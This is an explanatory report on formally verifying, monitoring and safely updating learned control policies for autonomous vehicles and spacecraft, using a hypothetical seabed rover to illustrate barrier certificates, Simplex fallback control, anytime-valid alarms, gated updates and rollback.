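*Reachability analysis* starts with a set of possible positions, calculates everywhere the vehicle could be one step later, and repeats. Each step slightly overestimates the set, and the overestimates accumulate. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, points out that this accumulation limits such tools to finite periods. The periods can be very short. In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues analysed seven seconds of driving by a small racing car.

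A *barrier certificate* can cover unlimited time. It is a function B that gives every state of the system a number, and its behaviour along every path shows that a system starting in a safe region never enters an unsafe one. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, give these conditions for a system that moves in steps:

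1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every state x in which the system may start.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. B(next state) ≤ λ × B(x) for every state x that is not unsafe, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

If B is zero or negative now, the third condition keeps it zero or negative at every later step. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the system never reaches one. In continuous time, the third condition instead requires B to be falling wherever it equals zero.

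Let d be Limpet's distance in metres from the edge of a trench, with d ≤ 0 counted as unsafe. Limpet starts at least 20 metres away. The function B = 10 − d is then at most −10 at the start and at least 10 at or past the edge, so it meets the first two conditions. With λ = 0.5, B meets the third condition beyond a line 10 metres from the edge if each step takes Limpet at most halfway to that line. From 30 metres, Limpet could approach to 20, then 15, then 12.5, while B rose from −20 to −10, −5 and −2.5, staying below zero. If Limpet were closer to the edge than the line, the third condition would require the policy to bring it at least halfway back to the line in one step.

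Real systems rarely have such an obvious B, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. They usually train it on sample states, check it with a verifier, and retrain it if the verifier finds a counterexample. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and verification by calculating the training error over whole sets of states, so that an error of zero proves the certificate is valid. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) explains that a certificate is sufficient for safety, but a system may still be safe if no certificate is found.

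### Checking a whole mission

Some properties concern the mission as a whole, such as whether Limpet could ever end up between two sites with too little battery to reach either. Engineers can examine such properties with *model checking*, which explores every state of a simplified model. A model with 11 battery levels, 20 sites, 7 days and a link that is either up or down has 11 × 20 × 7 × 2 = 3,080 states, which a computer can search almost instantly. If a sequence of events leads to a bad state, the search returns that sequence. The search can also find deadlocks, such as the one that stopped NASA's Remote Agent software in flight in 1999. The model has to stay simple, because recording Limpet's position to the nearest metre in a 10-kilometre square would multiply those 3,080 states by 100 million.

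The model can leave the choice of route open, so that the search tries every choice. A property that passes then holds for any policy, trained or untrained. Few useful properties will pass, because the search also covers bad policies, such as one that always picks the longest route and drains the battery. Engineers therefore have to assume something about the policy.

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* makes that assumption explicit and splits the proof into two parts:

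1. The rest of the vehicle is safe, provided that the learned part meets assumption A.
2. The learned part meets assumption A.

Together these prove that the whole system is safe. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) shows how a computer can generate the assumption A. The example is an aircraft that taxis by camera, with a neural network estimating its position on the taxiway. The algorithm analyses only the controller and the aircraft's motion, leaving out the network and the camera.

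In a smaller version of the problem, Limpet is 3, 2 or 1 steps from a trench, and distance 0 means that it has fallen in. A learned component reads the sonar and reports "clear" or "close". The controller moves one step towards the trench after "clear" and one step away after "close". The algorithm marks 0 as an error and works backwards. At distance 1, a report of "clear" leads to the error, so the algorithm forbids it. At distances 2 and 3, Limpet can still stay safe after either report, so the algorithm allows both. It therefore generates the assumption that the component always reports "close" at distance 1.

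This is the *weakest* assumption that guarantees Limpet stays out of the trench, because any component that breaks it could let Limpet fall in. Engineers can also use it to see where accuracy matters. Sonar errors at distance 3, however frequent, don't endanger the vehicle, although they may waste time.

The second part of the proof is harder. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible for their camera network because the network is complex and nobody can model every change in the light. They propose monitoring the assumption during operation instead. Peper and colleagues replace the fixed assumption with measured error rates. They use recorded runs to estimate a range for each probability in the model, and a model checker calculates the highest chance of failure within those ranges.

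### Which proofs survive a change of weights

Suppose the operators' rankings now change the weights of Limpet's policy, while the rest of the vehicle stays the same.

| Proof | After the weights change |
|---|---|
| Limits on the network's outputs | Redo, unless the old proof covered a range that includes the new weights |
| States that the vehicle can reach | Redo |
| Barrier certificate | Keep conditions 1 and 2, and recheck condition 3 |
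| The rest of the vehicle is safe under assumption A | Still valid |
| The learned part meets assumption A | Redo |

The barrier certificate's first two conditions still hold when the policy changes because they depend only on B, the starting states and the unsafe states. The third condition depends on where the policy moves the vehicle. If retraining produced a policy that always moved Limpet four metres towards the trench, Limpet could go from 12 metres away to 8, and B would rise from −2 to 2. The certificate would fail, and the engineers would need another certificate or another policy.

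Small changes can matter just as much for a network's outputs. In the speed example, h₂ has a weight of −1 in the output. If training changes that weight to −0.9, the same two cases still prove that the speed is never negative. But at −1.2, the speed on firm ground with an empty battery becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and Limpet reverses.

Ugare and colleagues calculate how large a change to a network's last layer can be before the old set of cases may stop working. For a property of a single output, their limit simplifies to:

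allowed change = margin ÷ largest size of the previous layer's output

If Limpet's engineers tolerated reversing at up to 0.3, the old network would have a margin of 0.3. The size of the hidden layer's output, √(h₁² + h₂²), is at most 2, so the allowed change is 0.3/2 = 0.15. Going from −1 to −1.2 is a change of 0.2, so the engineers would have to check the new network, even though its lowest speed of −0.2 is acceptable.

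For larger changes, Ugare and colleagues built a tool called IVAN that reuses part of the old proof. It drops the splits that helped least and starts the new proof from the rest. The result is still a full proof for the new network. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting again for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. In the best case, it was 43 times as fast, and the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

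Many of those tests changed the networks only by rounding their weights, and coarser rounding reduced the benefit. For one network that reads handwritten digits, verification was 4.4 times as fast with 16-bit weights and 2.0 times as fast with 8-bit weights. Retraining on operator feedback could change the weights more than rounding does. The time saved matters less for gated updates, since a team that updates a small network every 13 weeks can wait a few hours for a proof. It would matter more if Limpet had to verify its own policy overnight on a low-power processor.

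Other kinds of reuse have narrower conditions. Elsaleh and colleagues save the dead ends from one proof to speed up the next by up to 1.9 times, but the saved results are valid only for the same network and a narrower question. This would help engineers who ask many questions about one version of Limpet's policy, but they would have to discard the saved results after an update. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) presents a method that stores a certificate for each proved property and uses it to guide retraining, so that the new network is more likely to keep the property.

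Re-verification can also become much simpler if the original proof was general enough. *Vancomycert* describes an earlier method, VerSAILLE, that derives a specification for the network from a set of control actions proved safe for unlimited time. Any network that meets the specification has the same safety guarantee. After an update, engineers would only need to check the network's outputs against the specification, without analysing the vehicle's motion again.

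### When the surroundings change

A barrier certificate can also fail while the policy stays the same. If an underwater landslide drops boulders on Limpet's route, some safe states become unsafe, and condition 2 no longer holds there. Lv and colleagues repair the certificate locally, inside a box drawn around the new obstacle, and keep the old policy and certificate outside it. Inside the box, their method first adjusts only the last layer of the certificate. If that fails, it adjusts the policy as well, and if that also fails, it retrains both. Finally, it checks that the vehicle cannot get past the barrier when it crosses the edge of the box.

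The method restored the proof every time on four small simulated control problems with five new obstacles each, although the repaired systems earned 16.2 per cent less reward on average. Lv and colleagues report that it was on average 17.3 times as fast as retraining everything, but that average covers only three cases, with speed-ups of about 3.5, 22 and 26, because the other retraining runs failed to finish within two hours. One repair for a simulated pendulum took more than 15 minutes on a 32-core workstation, which has far more computing power than a seabed vehicle is likely to carry. Limpet would also have to detect the boulders correctly, since the method takes the obstacle's position as given.

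### Fixing the policy before launch

Designers can avoid re-verification by calculating the whole policy before departure and never changing it. *Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning* (Kim, Warner and colleagues, 2025) presents such a policy for the Enceladus Orbilander, a proposed mission to search for life on a moon of Saturn. The policy determines which of six instruments to use on an ice sample, whether to collect more, and when to declare that the sample does or does not contain signs of life.

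The spacecraft cannot directly observe whether a sample contains life, so it keeps a *belief*, the probability that life is present, and updates it after each measurement. A solver on the ground calculates the best action for each combination of belief and sample volume, which produces a lookup table. The spacecraft adapts by looking up its new state in the table after each measurement, but the table itself is a frozen policy.

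In simulation, one such policy missed life in 31.7 per cent of the samples that contained it and reported life in 31.9 per cent of those that did not. The mission's existing plan, which collects enough material for every instrument and then runs them all, had corresponding error rates of 72.4 and 68.9 per cent. Kim and colleagues did not prove a safety property for their policies, although a table this small would suit a model checker.

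Inspecting the table also exposed a validation problem. The policy with the low error rates often declared a result after using only a few instruments, even with plenty of material left. Another policy gathered more evidence first, as the team thought scientists would want, but its error rates were about 59 per cent. People can resolve this conflict before launch, but they cannot be sure that the table suits Enceladus, because its probabilities come from published research and expert judgement rather than samples from the moon.

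Operators could later replace a table through a gated update. A table that assigns one of nine actions to each combination of 100 belief levels and 100 sample volumes needs about 40,000 bits, which would take 42 minutes to send at Voyager 1's command rate.

### Learning inside a proved region

The other design lets the vehicle keep learning but limits how far its weights can move. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes the basic method of giving each weight a range and bounding the network's output for all the ranges at once. The proof then holds for every network with weights inside those ranges. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for the largest region around the current weights where the proof holds, to leave the most room for learning.

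Suppose the last weight in Limpet's speed network starts at −0.5 and the others stay fixed. Any value from −1 to 0 keeps the speed from going negative, so the region extends 0.5 on either side of the starting value. If a ranking from the operators pushes the weight to −1.2, Limpet sets it to −1. This check takes little computing, and it works for onboard learning because nobody has to see the new policy to know it has the proved property.

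*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies this to policies that choose among a few actions. Engineers list the unsafe actions in every state, and the method finds a region in which every policy prefers a safe action. A policy passes the method's test if the total probability it gives to all k safe actions is more than k/(k + 1). With three safe actions, the total must exceed 75 per cent. At least one safe action then has more than 25 per cent, and the unsafe actions share less than 25 per cent, so the most probable action is safe.

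The researchers trained policies to cross a small grid of ice without falling into holes, then retrained them on a grid with the holes in different places. All the retrained policies learned the new grid. On the original grid, policies retrained in the ordinary way avoided the holes only 10 per cent of the time and never reached the goal. Policies retrained with a standard method that discourages changes to important weights avoided the holes 60 per cent of the time and reached the goal 30 per cent. Policies that stayed inside the proved region never fell in and reached the goal 90 per cent of the time.

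However, the guarantee covers only the original grid. It ensures that a policy stays safe around the hazards it already handles, not around new ones. For Limpet, the guarantee would cover only the terrain engineers had described before departure. The method also needs a finite list of states and a starting policy that is already safe, and the region may not contain any policy that does the new task well. If a mission adds requirements, the weights must stay inside every requirement's region, so the room for learning can only stay the same or shrink.

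The choice between the two designs depends on which mistakes the engineers expect. A precomputed table is easier to inspect and suits a decision with few inputs and well-understood hazards. Learning inside a region can correct a policy that wastes energy or picks dull sites, if the correction fits inside the region. Neither design protects against a hazard the engineers left off their list.

### The gap between the model and the sea

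All these proofs describe a model, and the seabed may not match it. Ivanov and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch with their racing car, which steers using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They proved that several neural-network controllers would keep a modelled car at least 0.3 metres from the walls, then used those controllers to drive a real car. Even with reflective surfaces covered, the real car drove safely only about 90 per cent of the time, and it crashed more often when they were uncovered. Reflections made some walls look like gaps, an effect the model did not include.

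In that study, verifying the network took only about a tenth of the total verification time. Most of the work went into the car and its sensor, and the tool could handle only about 40 of the sensor's 1,081 beams. A proof for Limpet would probably have the same problem, since mud and sonar echoes are harder to describe than a square corridor.

A mission can partly close the gap by checking the proof's assumptions during operation. The assumption generated by Păsăreanu and colleagues' method can serve as a monitor on the network's reports. In the trench example, even a monitor that cannot observe the true distance can count reports, and a third "clear" in a row from distance 3 would break the assumption. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that rechecks a certificate over the region the vehicle could enter next. With such checks, the operators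 have to trust only that the monitor will detect a mismatch between the seabed and the model in time, rather than that the whole seabed matches the model.

That works for assumptions somebody has written down and the vehicle can measure. Leahy and colleagues point out that engineers cannot model features of the environment they do not know about. The same limit applies to the specification. A proof that Limpet follows its written rules would not have prevented the squashed mud.

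## Monitoring and fallback control during the mission

Engineers can also protect a vehicle whose policy nobody has proved safe. In *runtime assurance*, a simple, trusted monitor can override a complex policy and switch control to a safe fallback. Engineers mainly check the monitor and the fallback, which stay the same when operator feedback changes the policy.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the *Simplex architecture*. It repeats these steps in every control cycle, which may last a fraction of a second:

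1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If the fallback could still recover the vehicle from that state, the vehicle carries out the action.
4. If not, the fallback takes control.

A vehicle can be safe now but unable to stay safe, for example if it is two metres from a trench and moving too fast to stop. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes *admissible* states, which meet every safety limit, from *recoverable* states, from which the fallback can keep the system within those limits from then on. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of related methods, also requires the fallback to bring the system, within a fixed time and without breaking a limit on the way, to a set of states where it can remain indefinitely.

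Suppose Limpet is driving at 0.5 metres per second down a slippery slope towards a trench, and its fallback is to brake. If braking takes 0.05 metres per second off its speed every second, then:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 0.25 ÷ 0.1 = 2.5 metres

If the monitor checks once a second, Limpet can travel another 0.5 metres before the next check. The monitor therefore has to brake as soon as the trench is less than 3 metres away. This calculation doesn't use the policy's weights, so it remains valid after a gated update or a night of onboard learning.

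A self-driving car's fallback can be to pull over and wait for a tow truck. If Limpet stops in deep ooze on the seabed, it may sink and never move again, so its fallback has to end on ground it can leave.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the policy, or control could keep switching between the policy and the fallback at the boundary. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the fallback keeps control long enough to stabilise the vehicle.

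### How far ahead to predict

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex design on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The fallback used two versions of a standard path-following controller, a slower one that could recover from more situations and a faster one that usually recovered sooner. They then deliberately disrupted the robot's driving, for example by reversing the main controller's steering.

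In 4,000 simulated runs, the monitor predicted one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never strayed beyond the 1-metre limit. That simulation used the same equations of motion as the safety calculation. In a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and noisy sensors, the robot broke the limit when the monitor predicted up to 0.25 seconds ahead, but not when it predicted 0.5 seconds ahead. The physical robot strayed by between 5.4 and 11.4 metres when the monitor predicted one cycle ahead. With 0.5 seconds, it still broke the limit three times when it could switch between the two fallbacks. With 0.75 seconds, it stayed within 0.7 metres in every test.

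Jäger and colleagues also used the design to protect a frozen neural network policy that had learned to drive from human demonstrations. In three runs on an urban track, with a prediction of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the fallback took over about once per run, for at most about a second.

According to the proof, a prediction time of one cycle was enough, but the hardware needed up to 15. Jäger and colleagues found the longer time by trial, and they suggest adding wheel slip and delays to the original calculation so that engineers would not have to tune it. Limpet's engineers could tune the prediction time on a test site, but one that works on coastal sand might be too short in ooze. They could choose a very cautious setting, but this would interrupt more safe drives.

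### What engineers still have to trust

Simplex removes the need to trust the policy, but several other parts have to work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and only if the monitor and the fallback run in every cycle. An operating system crash can stop both. Limpet's engineers could run them on a separate small processor, which would also keep overnight retraining from slowing them down.

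The monitor's sensors matter just as much. If the sonar shows a trench six metres away when it is really two, Limpet will fall in even though the braking rule works as designed.

*GURU*, a company paper on automating high-risk engineering work (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), rejects using the policy's own confidence as the monitor, even if that saves effort, because a learned model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions and its confidence has all the same blind spots.

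A fallback is easiest to verify when it is simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground and uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its fallback. Some missions need a more capable fallback that nobody can verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance proof of the fallback. In one of its case studies, neural networks keep groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks occasionally give unsafe commands. This approach moves work from the ground to the vehicle, whose processor must finish each check in time.

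### When the fallback wears out

Over five years, Limpet's tracks will wear down, which will weaken the fallback. If the worn tracks brake only half as hard, the stopping distance on the same slope doubles to 5 metres. If the monitor still triggers braking 3 metres from the edge, Limpet will go at least 2 metres over it, even though the monitor, the fallback software and the policy have not changed. *Viability under Degraded Control Authority* (2023) notes that gradual wear often reduces a system's performance when its designers did not allow for it.

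Engineers can plan for a weaker fallback from the start. *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) requires a spacecraft to have a workable escape manoeuvre from every point on its path, even if some thrusters are stuck off. Limpet's engineers could assume from the first day that its brakes work at only half strength, but Limpet would then have to avoid some ground that it could cross safely while its tracks were new.

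Engineers can also calculate how much protection remains. *Prescribed-Performance Tracking Under Limited and Degraded Actuation* (2026) derives conditions under which controllers that keep a system within set limits can still do so after a partial loss of thrust or braking. It also gives a period during which the physical limit will still hold after a complete loss. Such calculations need an up-to-date estimate of the damage. Limpet could brake on safe, flat ground once a month and transmit its stopping distance, which would need only a few bytes. The operators could then increase the 3-metre limit before Limpet reached a slope. Since the new limit would change a trusted component, they should treat it as a gated update and test it with the current policy and fallback.

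### Alarms that operators can check at any time

The Simplex monitor checks one action at a time. A slow decline in the vehicle or the policy shows up only over many observations, and repeated testing produces false alarms. If the operators tested each month's data separately, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, they would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in five years (1 − 0.95^60).

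An *anytime-valid* monitor avoids this by keeping a score that behaves like the money of a gambler betting against the safety claim. The score starts at 1, and each observation multiplies it by a factor that depends on how the bet turned out. If the claim is true, the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. Operators who raise the alarm at 20 therefore have at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, however often they look.

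Suppose the claim is that Limpet's weekly decisions fail 1 per cent of the time, and the operators worry that the true rate is 5 per cent. Each factor is the probability of the result at 5 per cent divided by its probability at 1 per cent:

- after a failure, multiply the score by 0.05/0.01 = 5;
- after a success, multiply it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

At a true rate of 1 per cent, the average factor is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair.

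| Record | Score | Alarm at 20? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 successes and 2 failures | 20.3 | Yes |
| 6 successes and 2 failures | 19.5 | No |
| 100 successes | 0.016 | No |
| 100 successes, then 4 failures | 10.1 | No |
| 100 successes, then 5 failures | 50.5 | Yes |

Learning is less likely to invalidate this guarantee than the bound from a failure-free record, which requires independent decisions and an unchanging system. The score requires only that each decision, whichever version of the policy makes it, has at most a 1 per cent chance of failure given everything that happened before it. The false-alarm limit then holds even if the policy changes every night. However, the absence of an alarm does not prove that the claim is true.

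Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply this kind of score to barrier certificates, the functions used to prove that a system stays out of unsafe states. In their version, which allows for random disturbances, the certificate's value B should not rise on average. After each step:

new score = old score × (1 + bet × change in B)

The monitor sets the size of each bet from recent changes in B, giving older changes less weight. If B has been falling on balance, the monitor bets nothing, so a long good spell does not lower the score the way 100 successes did for Limpet. The drawback is that the first bad step after a good spell adds nothing to the score.

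In simulation, with a valid certificate and a 5 per cent limit on false alarms, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9 per cent. When an added disturbance made a certificate invalid, the alarm rate exceeded 5 per cent for 82 per cent of the starting states. However, an alarm does not mean that an accident will follow. With the same disturbance and a stricter setting, the monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of runs, but no run became unsafe.

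Cao and colleagues also monitored a simulated robot arm whose learned policy stayed fixed during each run. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push, and locked the arm's joints when the monitor raised an alarm. This reduced the number of runs in which the arm left its permitted workspace from 83 to 19 out of 180. To react faster, they had lowered the alarm threshold early in each run, which by their formula raises the false-alarm limit from 10 to about 27 per cent. With the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. Even with the lower threshold, some faults pushed the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor's score could rise far enough to trigger an alarm. This type of monitor therefore complements a Simplex monitor, which can respond to a single dangerous action.

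### Restarting the score

Limpet's simple score becomes very slow to raise an alarm after a good start. If the failure rate jumped to 5 per cent after 100 successes, the alarm would take at least 172 more weeks on average, but only 160 weeks of the mission would remain. With a fresh score of 1, the alarm would take at least 73 weeks on average.

Restarting the score with each new version of the policy restores this sensitivity, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, as repeated tests of candidate policies do. If that chance were limited to 5 per cent per version and the periods were independent, the limit for a mission with 20 versions would be 64 per cent. The actual rate would be lower because Limpet makes so few decisions per version.

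Dividing a total allowance of 5 per cent equally among the versions would raise the threshold to 400, so Limpet would have to fail four times in 13 weeks to set off the alarm. Cao and colleagues also describe halving the allowance at each restart, which works for any number of restarts. But by the 20th version the threshold would be about 21 million, and Limpet would have to fail 11 times in 13 weeks.

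The better solution is to monitor something that happens more often than serious failures. Limpet could compare its predicted and measured track slip every few metres and gather thousands of observations in a month. The operators would still have to check whether slip gives early warning of the failures they care about.

### Trial running and staged release

Good monitoring also lets operators try a new policy before they rely on it. In *shadow mode*, the old policy stays in control while the new one receives live data and logs the actions it would have taken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, places this step after offline tests, simulator stress tests and replays on a digital twin. A limited release follows, and full release comes only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the rollback to the old version.

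Shadow mode can reveal faults that earlier tests miss. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of software upgrades for robots and similar agents, isolated tests caught 60 per cent of the detected faults and shadow mode caught the other 40 per cent. The study attributes these further detections to shadow mode's live inputs, irregular timing and richer tasks.

Limpet's operators could upload a new policy and leave it inactive for 13 weeks. Each week both policies would score the same sonar and camera data, the old one would drive, and Limpet would report both choices. This would test the new policy on data from real ooze rather than simulated ooze. But 13 comparisons are very few, and they would not show how the new policy's routes would have turned out. Limpet could get more comparisons by replaying stored scenes from earlier drives, if it had enough memory and power to spare.

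A company with many vehicles can limit a release by putting the new version on a few of them. Limpet's operators can limit only where and when the new policy drives, for example by trying it first on gentle ground.

Each trial also uses up some of the risk the mission can accept. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves, that a safety bound for one round of updates does not cover the robot's lifetime. The chance of at least one accident is at most the sum of the bounds for each round. If each of Limpet's 20 updates carried up to a 0.5 per cent risk of losing the vehicle, the bound for all 20 would be 10 per cent. The survey adds that risk also builds up during trials of versions that the operators later reject.

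### Version records, gates and rollback

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version when a new one performs badly. It requires a stored copy of the old version and a record of which version was in control at each moment. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested rollback and a gate on a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg in a hole. A fixed schedule determined which of four learned skills controlled the robot, and only the skills changed between rounds. The records could therefore link any behaviour to a particular version, although a change in the surroundings could still have caused the behaviour.

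The researchers ran the experiment four times for each release rule, with 13 rounds of retraining per run. In three rounds of each run, they damaged the newly trained skills by adding random noise.

| Release rule | Damaged versions caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release every version | None | Average reward fell by 14.5% after damage |
| Gate: test before release | 12 of 12 | Gate also rejected 22.5% of undamaged versions |
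| Rollback: release, then reverse if reward drops | 9 of 12 | Average reward fell by 17.6% after damage |

The gate compared the old and new versions over 30 test attempts each, and accepted the new one if its average reward was no more than 10 per cent lower. Qin and colleagues caution that the gate's perfect score was almost guaranteed, because they chose damage well above that threshold. The 22.5 per cent rejection rate for undamaged updates is more informative. It ranged from zero in two runs to 50 per cent in another. Some of the rejected versions may have been worse than the old ones, since ordinary retraining can also do harm. At the same rate, Limpet's gate would reject four or five of 20 undamaged updates.

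All three of rollback's misses occurred in one run, where the damage reduced reward by less than the trigger level. The rule reversed a release only if reward fell more than 15 per cent below the median of the previous three rounds. Such a rule can miss a gradual decline completely. If reward fell by 5 per cent every round, each round would be only about 10 per cent below that median, and the rule would never act, even after 14 rounds had cut reward by half. Limpet's operators should therefore also compare each version with a fixed baseline, such as the policy's performance at departure.

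Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, designed a similar scheme for naval aviation, where cameras would track activity on the decks of aircraft carriers. Their image classifier keeps an active set of weights that learns from incoming pictures and a reserved set that changes only occasionally. The active weights replace the reserved ones under three conditions:

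- A human supervisor approves, unless the operators have switched off this requirement.
- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The old weights fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the system is set to maximise performance.

Replacing the classifier is called a gated update if a human approves each replacement, and onboard learning if not. The system cannot measure its accuracy on live pictures because nobody labels them, so its monitor uses signs such as how much a picture differs from the training data. The monitor also reruns a stored test set to detect whether the classifier has become less accurate on what it learned earlier.

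Goodman and colleagues tested the scheme on handwritten digits that gradually rotated, not on pictures of ships. Retraining kept accuracy higher when the pictures changed slowly, but made no significant difference when they changed quickly. The paper does not establish how fast a change must be before retraining stops helping. It gives the quick change as 10 degrees per step and the slow one as 5 to 20 degrees, and each result is an average of only three runs. For Limpet, the experiment supports the general idea that retraining can keep up with slow wear or seasonal change better than with a sudden move to new terrain.

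### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores the earlier software but leaves the vehicle in the position and physical condition it reached under the newer policy. Zhou and colleagues note that an earlier policy cannot reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction. If the newer policy wore out a track, the earlier policy would have to drive with the worn track.

The old policy may also be unsafe in its new situation. Suppose engineers tested it only on slopes up to 15 degrees, and its replacement has driven onto an 18-degree slope. If the operators restore the old policy there, it will start in conditions it was never tested in. They should first have the fallback bring Limpet to ground the old policy can handle. Qin and colleagues point out that an old version's skill also depends on surroundings that may have changed since its training. A policy from year one learned to drive with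 new tracks, so by year four, when the tracks are worn, it might perform worse than the faulty version it replaces.

### Overrides that hide a worsening policy

An effective safety monitor can make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose Limpet's policy proposes one dangerous route in its first year and ten in its third, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of them. Limpet still has a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 10) of driving no dangerous routes in the third year. Operators who see only the routes Limpet drove could easily conclude that the policy is as safe as it was in the first year.

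Learning can make this worse. If the weekly report shows a good drive but omits the override, the operators may reward the policy for a route that the fallback chose. The policy could then learn to propose more dangerous routes, because the monitor protects it from the consequences. Zhou and colleagues warn that frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy, and that leaving them out of the records can make assisted success look like evidence that the policy is safe on its own.

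Their remedy is to log proposed and executed actions separately. Limpet's report could include the route the policy proposed, the route Limpet drove, and, if they differed, a short code for the reason. The operators could then judge the policy by its proposals and track the override rate with an anytime-valid score. They should also record every change to the monitor's settings, because raising an alarm threshold to reduce interruptions can hide declining safety.

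A high override rate may mean that the monitor is faulty. Qin and colleagues tested a safety layer that reduced violations of safety limits by at least 98 per cent on five of six simulated tasks. The layer replaced nearly every action with no movement, because someone had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the robot's workspace. On the only task that the robot ever completed without the layer, adding it cut the success rate from 2 per cent to zero. The layer had seemed almost perfect because the researchers originally counted violations but not completed tasks.

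Overrides can also increase because the terrain has become more difficult. To check this, Limpet's operators could run the original policy in shadow mode on the same scenes. If the monitor would have blocked the original policy's proposals just as often, the terrain is the more likely cause. If it would have blocked far fewer of them, the retraining has probably made the policy worse.

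## Tests of learned policies in orbit and on physical robots

A policy, a monitor or a proof that works on a computer can still fail on real hardware, as the racing car and the delivery robot showed. Spacecraft engineers have rarely been able to check for this in space. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 papers on reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Three report tests in orbit, and two of those describe the same flight.

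| Main type of test | Papers |
|---|---|
| In orbit | 3 |
| Physical testbed | 4 |
| Real hardware in a closed loop with a simulation | 5 |
| Flight processor or flight software | 2 |
| Simulation with many random or unfamiliar conditions | 52 |
| Detailed simulation of the spacecraft's motion | 6 |
| Simplified or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 |

Each paper appears once, in the highest row that fits it. A study that used both a testbed and random simulations counts only as a testbed study, so the table understates how many papers ran random simulations. Lu and colleagues say the order of the rows is a counting rule and does not rank the evidence.

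A test counts as in orbit here only if the learned policy ran on board and used real flight measurements to influence control or mission decisions. This rule excludes HOPAS, a learned correction to a standard controller that engineers prepared for OPS-SAT, a small European Space Agency (ESA) satellite. They tested the software connections for HOPAS in orbit but ran the learned part only in simulation and on the ground.

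### Pointing a satellite

InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite developed by two German universities, reached orbit in January 2025. It turns by changing the speed of three small flywheels called reaction wheels. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that took over control of these wheels. Once a second, the network takes 39 numbers as input, including the pointing error, the rotation rate and the wheel speeds, and outputs a torque for each wheel.

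The team trained the network entirely in simulation. To keep it from relying on exact values, they varied the simulated satellite from run to run, a technique called *domain randomisation*. For example, they changed the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent on each axis and added sensor noise based on measurements in a vacuum chamber.

After launch, the project tightened its safety limits and capped rotation at 20 degrees per second. The original network had trained without that limit, but it still completed its first turn in orbit on 30 October 2025. The team then retrained it on the ground with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second, a threshold the satellite's operators recommended, and uploaded the result. This resembles a gated update, although the change came from a new rule rather than feedback on the policy's behaviour. Between uploads, the satellite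 ran a frozen policy.

In December 2025, the retrained network made seven turns in one experiment, six of them identical. A turn succeeded if the error on every axis stayed below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds. The network succeeded on all seven turns, and the satellite's existing controller succeeded on three out of seven. On six turns from different starting positions, the network succeeded six times and the existing controller twice.

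The comparison was unfair to the existing controller, which engineers had tuned by hand for a mission whose most demanding task allows an error of 17 degrees. It completed all seven turns when Djebko and colleagues relaxed the tolerance to 1.8 degrees, and all six varied turns at 2 degrees. It also moved more smoothly than the learned controller. They therefore call the existing controller a "contextual reference".

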